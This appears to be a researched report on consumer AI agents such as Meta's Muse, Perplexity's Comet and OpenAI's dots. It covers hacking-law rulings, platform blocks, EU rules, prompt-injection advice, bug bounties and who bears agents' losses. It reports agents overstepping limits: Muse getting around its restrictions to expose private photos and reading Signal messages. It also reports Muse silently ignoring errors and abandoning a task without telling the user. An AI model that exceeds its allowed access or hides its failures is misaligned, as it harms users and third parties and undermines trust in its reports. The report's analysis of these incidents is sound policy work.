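For now, a customer's permission gives Perplexity limited protection from Amazon's hacking claims. The appeals court judged only who would probably win. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the case as the first to raise the question and stresses that the court answered it on the facts presented. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision potentially gives AI developers "a measure of protection".

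An earlier Ninth Circuit case shows how different facts could change the answer. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered users' social-media accounts in one place, and some users gave it their Facebook logins. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held in 2016 that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though those users had consented. Once Facebook sent a letter telling Power Ventures to stop, further access broke the law. The judges in Amazon's case did not think this precedent settled the question of Comet.

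It may be a closer match for the always-on agents. Muse's browser runs on Meta's computers and each of OpenAI's dots has its own computer, so the machine that contacts the shop belongs to the company, not the customer. A court might still treat the customer as the one accessing the site, since the agent acts on the customer's instructions. But these companies could not use the argument that worked for Perplexity, that its servers never contact Amazon's. An agent that works in the cloud can run errands overnight and keep its failures away from the user's computer, but one that works in the user's own browser is legally safer for its maker.

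Amazon has two other ways to refuse an agent, even if a customer has given that agent a password and a card. It can forbid agents in its terms of service, which the August ruling did not affect, and enforce those terms against customers who accepted them, for instance by closing an account. It can also block agents technically, because a ruling that an agent is not hacking does not oblige a shop to serve it. Amazon blocked Muse in September after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from the agent entirely, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). It plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026).

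Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse, and these have some merit. A shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't apply extra checks to the agent's purchases, and every shop has to handle complaints when an order goes wrong. There are also open questions about how agent makers treat the data they collect. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports on a case brought in November over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. This is an allegation, and it concerns what Perplexity learns about its users more than any danger to Amazon.

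But Bishop also describes the block as part of a wider fight over who will control the shopping experience and the customer relationship. An agent that goes straight to one product skips the recommendations and advertisements on the way. It can also compare Amazon's price with a competitor's in seconds. So Amazon would have a commercial reason to keep rival agents out even if they were perfectly secure.

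### European rules on opening up devices

In the European Union, by contrast, the Digital Markets Act requires the makers of the main operating systems to let competitors use the same device features as their own services do, free of charge. The Act applies to the largest technology platforms, known as gatekeepers, and carries fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Under this rule, a rival AI assistant should be able to do roughly what the phone maker's own assistant can do on a phone.

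In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings on the Android functions that Gemini uses, and it set itself six months to finish. The proceedings are meant to settle the technical details of what Google has to provide, such as which functions a competitor can use and under what conditions. Proceedings of this kind don't accuse a company of breaking the law.

*Gemini Spark* (Belfiore, 2026, in French) reports that Apple responded to the same law in June by indefinitely postponing its new Siri AI in the European Union, because it disagreed with the Commission about giving competing assistants comparable access. Apple had proposed an intermediate arrangement called Trusted System Agent.

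There is little evidence that Gemini Spark is absent for the same reason. Belfiore notes that Google's documentation gives no reason for keeping Spark out of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Digital Markets Act can't be the whole explanation, since it does not apply in Switzerland or the United Kingdom, or in Nigeria, which Google also left out in July. Privacy law fits the list of excluded countries better, because Switzerland and the United Kingdom have data-protection laws similar to the European Union's. But these laws don't rule out such agents, since OpenAI now offers dots in the same European countries.

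### Official advice

Security and consumer authorities have published advice on agents, which companies can ignore without penalty unless a law requires the same thing. Some of the clearest comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the Centre warned developers that they may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to limit the consequences by using ordinary software to restrict what the model can do. Meta, Google and OpenAI follow the same principle.

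In a January 2026 report on agents, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data-protection law, reminded organisations that they remain responsible for complying with that law when they develop or use an agent. In March the Competition and Markets Authority gave businesses similar advice about consumer law. The advice is not binding, but the laws are, and both bodies can impose fines under them.

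| Limit or advice | Who has to follow it | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|
| macOS permissions | Any app on a Mac that needs protected access | The operating system blocks the app |
| Amazon's terms of service | Customers who accept them | Closed accounts, contract claims, technical blocks |
| Federal and Californian hacking laws | Anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation | Damages, court orders, prosecution |
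| Digital Markets Act | The largest platforms, within the European Union | Fines of up to 10% of turnover |
| National Cyber Security Centre's advice | Nobody | Nothing, unless another law requires the same step |

Only the first of these and Amazon's technical blocks can stop an agent before it acts. The laws are enforced afterwards, through penalties and court orders. None of them requires a consumer agent to meet a minimum standard of resistance to hijacking before it can read someone's mail.

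### Telling protection from self-interest

Gatekeepers have a good case for restricting agents. Most users cannot judge whether an agent's maker has secured it properly, and Apple or Amazon can refuse a badly built one for millions of people. A fixed limit in the operating system also works even when the user is tired and the agent has been hijacked. On this view, a law that forces a phone maker to open sensitive functions to every competitor increases the number of companies whose mistakes can expose a user's messages.

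Critics reply that a company with its own agent is a poor judge of its rivals. If only Apple's assistant can work across an iPhone, or only Amazon's can shop on Amazon, users have to accept that company's prices, privacy terms and security, even though a competitor might protect them better. The platform owner's agent isn't necessarily safe, as SafeBreach showed when it hijacked Google's Gemini through notifications on Android, which Google also owns.

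Opening a function to rival assistants could make users more or less safe, depending on which assistants they move to, so neither side can win the argument in general. In an invented example, a million people let their phone maker's assistant read their notifications, and hostile notifications hijack it 0.1% of the time. The law then opens the function to rivals, and 200,000 people switch. The average hijack rate rises to 0.18% if the rivals are hijacked 0.5% of the time, but falls to 0.09% if they are hijacked 0.05% of the time. People who had no assistant before would add to the total number of hijacks in both cases, though they would also get some use out of it.

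The Digital Markets Act already contains a test for such disputes. A platform may take measures to protect the integrity of its operating system if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it can justify them. To apply this test to an agent, a regulator would need information that companies rarely publish.

The most telling test is whether the gatekeeper's own agent follows the same rules as competitors' agents. If Siri can read messages after the user answers one mildly worded question, but a competitor's agent can do so only after the user gets through a page of red buttons, Apple would need to show that the competitor's agent is more dangerous. The difference may be legitimate if, for instance, Siri processes messages on the device and the competitor sends them to a server, which outside researchers could check.

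The regulator should also ask whether a narrower restriction would have dealt with the danger. Apple's new setting does well on this test because it separates Mail from Messages and lets the user decide. Amazon's block on Muse does worse because the customer can't override it and it covers the whole store, even though comparing prices is much less risky than spending money. Amazon could admit agents that identify themselves, let them search freely, and have the customer confirm each order on Amazon's own site. If an agent maker accepted those terms and Amazon still blocked its agent, security would be a much less convincing explanation.

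Identification would also require a concession from agent makers. If an agent identifies itself, a shop can watch for fraud and stop a hijacked agent without locking out its owner, but the shop can also easily block the agent. A maker that expects its agent to be blocked has a reason to let it pass for an ordinary customer, as Amazon accuses Perplexity of doing. A shop is more likely to get honest identification if it commits in advance to conditions for letting agents in.

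Figures on actual harm would help most. Amazon could publish how often purchases by agents lead to fraud or disputed charges, compared with purchases by customers themselves. Apple could report how many complaints about unauthorised access involve agents with Full Disk Access, and whether the number falls after macOS 27.3. If regulators force a platform to open a function, they could collect the same figures for each assistant that uses it and withdraw access from any that repeatedly fails. If a restriction prevents real losses, the gatekeeper should be able to show this with data, and a competitor that says the restriction was never needed should also be able to support its claim.

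## Release decisions and who bears the losses

Meta opened its Muse agent to the public on 8 September 2026. No law required the company to prove first that Muse could resist hijacking, so it set its own standard. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that Meta had delayed an April release to make Muse more secure. He said the extra work let Meta "hit the minimum bar we needed to", but that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake. He did not quantify that bar, so outsiders cannot check whether Muse met it.

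### What Meta knew before the launch

Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026. Sheasha admits that giving software unsupervised access to their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Meta also staged attacks on the agent and paid selected security researchers to look for flaws.

Employees were still reporting failures in launch week, according to internal posts that Paul saw. In the most serious, someone asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Another employee had Muse watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without telling the user. A colleague who was happier with Muse called it "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Meta did not respond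 to Reuters' questions about these incidents. The posts show that people inside Meta had seen Muse expose private data days before its public release, though not how often it failed.

Meta's engineers were meanwhile repairing the barrier around each user's virtual machine. Three Meta executives wrote in an internal post, which Koebler saw, that this work began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Meta launched Muse less than two weeks after that date, so some of the work probably continued while the public was using the agent. An anonymous source at Meta described "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one person's account of colleagues' views, and Koebler notes that a late security push is not necessarily unusual for a major product. Meta said it was proud of its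 work to make Muse safe.

Paul (2026) reported in November, in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, that more than two dozen internal posts since the launch describe Muse doing things nobody wanted. Muse sent one employee, who had never discussed banking with it, two bank balances along with its usual information on fishing weather. Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the model had made up many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

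With help from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, Reuters reproduced one of these cases, in which Muse read messages in the encrypted app Signal. This makes Meta's description of the case as an isolated incident hard to accept. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications, which one Meta employee had found switched on by default. On a Mac, it used the accessibility and screenshot permissions it received during setup.

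### What a bug bounty can find

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws to the company. Meta opened Muse's bounty to everyone on launch day. The top payment, $300,000, is for breaking out of a virtual machine into Meta's systems.

Meta pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, the same maximum it already paid for a flaw that let someone take over an account. The company therefore treats a hijacked agent as about as serious as a stolen account, which makes sense given how much of a person's life the agent can reach. Microsoft typically pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the person who carries it out.

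An outside researcher used the bounty to report a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, and Meta then added a clearer safety warning to Muse, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). But bounties suit flaws that a researcher can demonstrate on request. They are less likely to turn up a permission that ordinary users misunderstand, like the one that led Muse to give out Matt Robb's address. They also don't compensate people whom a flaw has already harmed.

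### Releasing an agent in stages

A company can also release an agent to a small group, fix the problems that appear, and then admit more people. If a fault harms one user in 10,000 each week, a company with 1,000 users would wait ten weeks on average for the first case. With 100,000 users, it would see about ten cases in the first week, enough to notice the problem. With ten million, the fault would harm about 1,000 people in that week.

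Meta released Muse only to people 18 and over, and at first only in the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse was free to try there from the start, whereas Google and OpenAI first offered their agents only to subscribers on expensive plans. Google took six months to offer a free version, which still lacked phone calls and purchases outside the United States. OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its $20 plan after nine weeks.

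By this measure Google was the most cautious of the three, though safety may not have been its main reason. Agents are expensive to run, so a company short of computing power would also start with its highest-paying customers. Those customers are probably more technically skilled than the average user of a free app, so their experience could make the agent look safer than it will be for everyone else. A staged release also protects people only if bad results would delay the next stage, and neither company appears to have published a failure rate that would have triggered a delay.

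### The dispute over whether companies rushed

Hed Kovetz, a co-founder of the security company Silverfort, would love an agent to handle some administrative work but doesn't trust Muse or dots with email, bank details or health records. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, Kovetz argues that leading technology companies rushed these products to market without enough security. Silverfort sells protection for logins and accounts, so it may gain from such worries, but the Meta source's account of the weeks before launch also supports his conclusion.

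The companies answer that private testing cannot remove every mistake. Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" but expects its safety systems to make them rarer and much less damaging. On this view, a company should release an agent once it has limited the possible damage, because real use reveals problems that its staff would never encounter.

Anthropic adds that holding an agent back means giving up benefits, which grow as agents take on work that once needed a person or a whole team. It limits this argument to products that the company can make safe, and it applied that condition to its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, when it judged the potential damage too high for release. But Anthropic's main example is its own developers' use of Claude, where the company gains from giving Claude more access and also suffers the loss if Claude takes down an internal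 service. With a consumer agent, the company earns the revenue, but the user may lose money when the agent fails.

Part of this dispute is about facts that Meta could establish. It could check whether the two bank balances belonged to another Muse user and publish the answer. It could also let outside specialists test the repairs to the virtual machines, and publish the number of serious failures it confirms per million tasks.

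Even with better figures, people would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that Muse would cause one user in 100,000 a serious loss each year. Among ten million users, that is 100 people. Meta could reasonably weigh their losses against the hours that the other users save, but Kovetz could reasonably reply that no one should have to risk their medical records to save time on email. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on whether those 100 people understood it and whether anyone compensates them.

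Paul reports that Mark Zuckerberg has rejected calls for industry-wide safety standards, arguing that companies already have reason to build safe products because they want to earn trust and avoid legal risk. The legal reason is weaker when the company bears a smaller share of the losses.

### What users agree to

Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does. Meta took the same approach at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it bought in 2026. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that Moltbook's new terms make users solely responsible for their agents' "actions and omissions".

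Stripe, the company behind Muse's payment service, Link, has similar terms. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) make users responsible for their purchases and for anything done with their credentials until they report a problem. For purchases on what Stripe calls an AI commerce platform, the shop's refund policy applies. Stripe generally limits its liability to a customer to $200 or the price of the order, whichever is greater, and American customers must take disputes to private arbitration instead of joining a class action. Consumer law can override some of these terms.

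A user's agreement with Meta or Stripe does not bind other people. The buyer who went to Robb's home never accepted Muse's terms, and neither did the friends whose letters an agent might leak.

### Link's purchase protection

Meta promoted Muse as the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. Meta lists free protections that include cover for lost or damaged items and price drops, returns without a fee, and a return guarantee. If Muse buys the wrong coat and the shop won't take it back, the user could recover the money through a return guarantee, even though the shop did nothing wrong.

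Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) limits the cover to United States residents buying eligible goods from eligible shops, and paying through Link does not guarantee that a purchase qualifies. Purchases made with Muse have their own coverage terms, with limits on time, amounts and the number of claims. Outside insurers provide the cover, and Stripe does not have to pay if they refuse. Stripe can also end the programme at any time. Customers whose Link accounts close for any reason cannot make new claims, even for earlier purchases.

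According to Link's *What's not covered for refund guarantee protection?*, the guarantee excludes several common purchases for an agent, including airline and concert tickets, perishable goods, second-hand items, personalised goods and professional services. If the separate terms for Muse have the same exclusions, the guarantee would not cover someone whose agent books a flight for the wrong day or orders far too much fresh fruit.

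### Cards, banks and unauthorised payments

American law limits what people lose when a thief uses their card. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives weaker protection for debit cards and bank transfers. Someone who reports a lost or stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the loss owes up to $50, but can owe $500 or more after waiting longer.

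Both laws depend on whether the payment was unauthorised, which is hard to decide when an agent made it. Credit-card use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A user who stores a card so that an agent can shop has given it some authority, so a bank could well treat a mistaken purchase as the user's own. Similarly, under the debit rules, a payment is not unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop that person's payments.

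The Ninth Circuit's August ruling on Perplexity could make such claims harder. The court reasoned that the assistant was only the customer's tool, and a bank might use that reasoning to argue that a mistaken purchase was the customer's own act. The ruling concerned hacking law, so it would not decide a card dispute. A hijacking victim would have a better case, because an outsider used the tool without permission, but the victim would have to show that the hijacking happened. This is even harder if the user tapped "yes" on an approval request, because that leaves a record of authorising the payment.

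| Loss | Protection to try first | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong item | The shop's returns policy, then Link's guarantee | Tickets, food, used goods and services |
| A thief uses a stolen card number | Legal limits on unauthorised use | Late reports, especially for debit cards |
| A hijacked agent makes a payment | The same legal limits | The user may have to show that the payment was unauthorised |
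| The agent leaks private messages | A complaint or lawsuit | Hard to trace and to price |
| A company closes the user's account | The company's appeal process | Errors that the company is slow to correct |

### What the law says about an agent's mistakes

An agent can also bind its user to a sale. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A seller whose agent accepts too low an offer may therefore have to honour it.

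California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Neither Meta nor a Muse user could therefore escape a stranger's claim by blaming the agent alone. The stranger would still have to prove the rest of the case, and a court could divide the blame.

The European Union has gone further by revising its Product Liability Directive to treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and companies cannot avoid it through their terms of service. OpenAI opened dots to Europeans a week before that date, so courts may have to decide whether a later update counts as a new product. The directive covers injury, damaged property,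 and the destruction or corruption of personal data, but not money that an agent simply spends badly.

### Losing the whole account

If a company shuts the account that an agent works in, the user can lose more than any single payment. A dispute over this began on 28 November 2026, when a developer named Noah posted a picture of a disabled Google account. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Noah had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's programming agent. Many developers took the post as proof that they could lose their email by using Google's AI. Noah said it was a secondary account, and Google restored it within a day.

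Google called the suspension a mistake that had "nothing to do with AI usage". Its automated systems for detecting hijacked accounts had raised a false alarm. Google said that when people break the rules for Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service. It also promised to let more people recover accounts through text-message verification.

On 1 December Google added part of this to its terms. Under the old terms, people who broke the rules risked their "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts". In the new terms, quoted in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026), Google promises "no impact on your broader Google account" and a way to appeal.

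The new terms limit punishment for breaking Antigravity's rules, but they would not have helped Noah, because Google had not accused him of breaking any. A false alarm can still close a whole account. Agents might make false alarms more likely, since an agent that logs in at three in the morning and clicks unusually fast may look much like an intruder. For someone whose Google account also receives password resets for other services, losing it for a week could do more harm than a bad purchase. Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and direct contact with someone at Google DeepMind, whereas most people have only an appeal form.

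### How liability changes what a company allows

Whether a company offers a risky feature can depend on who pays for the losses. Suppose an agent could buy small items without asking, and each year this earned the company $4 per user in fees, saved each user $5 worth of time and caused $12 in losses per user. The losses exceed the combined gains of $9, so the company should not offer the feature. But if the company pays none of the losses, it still makes $4 per user and has a reason to offer it. If it had to pay more than a third of the losses, it would lose money on the feature and withdraw it or make it safer.

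Liability can also lead companies to drop useful features. If the same feature saved each user $30 worth of time, it would be worth the $12 in losses. But a company that had to cover those losses out of $4 in fees would drop it unless users were willing to pay at least $8 more. Users might also be less careful about what they approved if their losses were always covered.

Damage to a company's reputation can partly replace legal liability, as Zuckerberg argues, but only for failures that people hear about. A user who can't tell a hijacking from an ordinary mistake may never report it as a hijacking.

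The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an agent is hijacked, that is usually the company, because users can't inspect the model or the hidden text that hijacked it. The company should also pay when it words a permission so vaguely that ordinary people misunderstand it. But if a user approves a clear and accurate request to book the wrong hotel, the loss should fall on the user, who was better placed to prevent the mistake. This division would push Meta towards narrower permissions and clearer requests without making it cover every purchase a user regrets.

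To decide who bears a loss, a court would need to know what went wrong, and the company holds most of the records. Under the revised European product liability directive, if a manufacturer ignores a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
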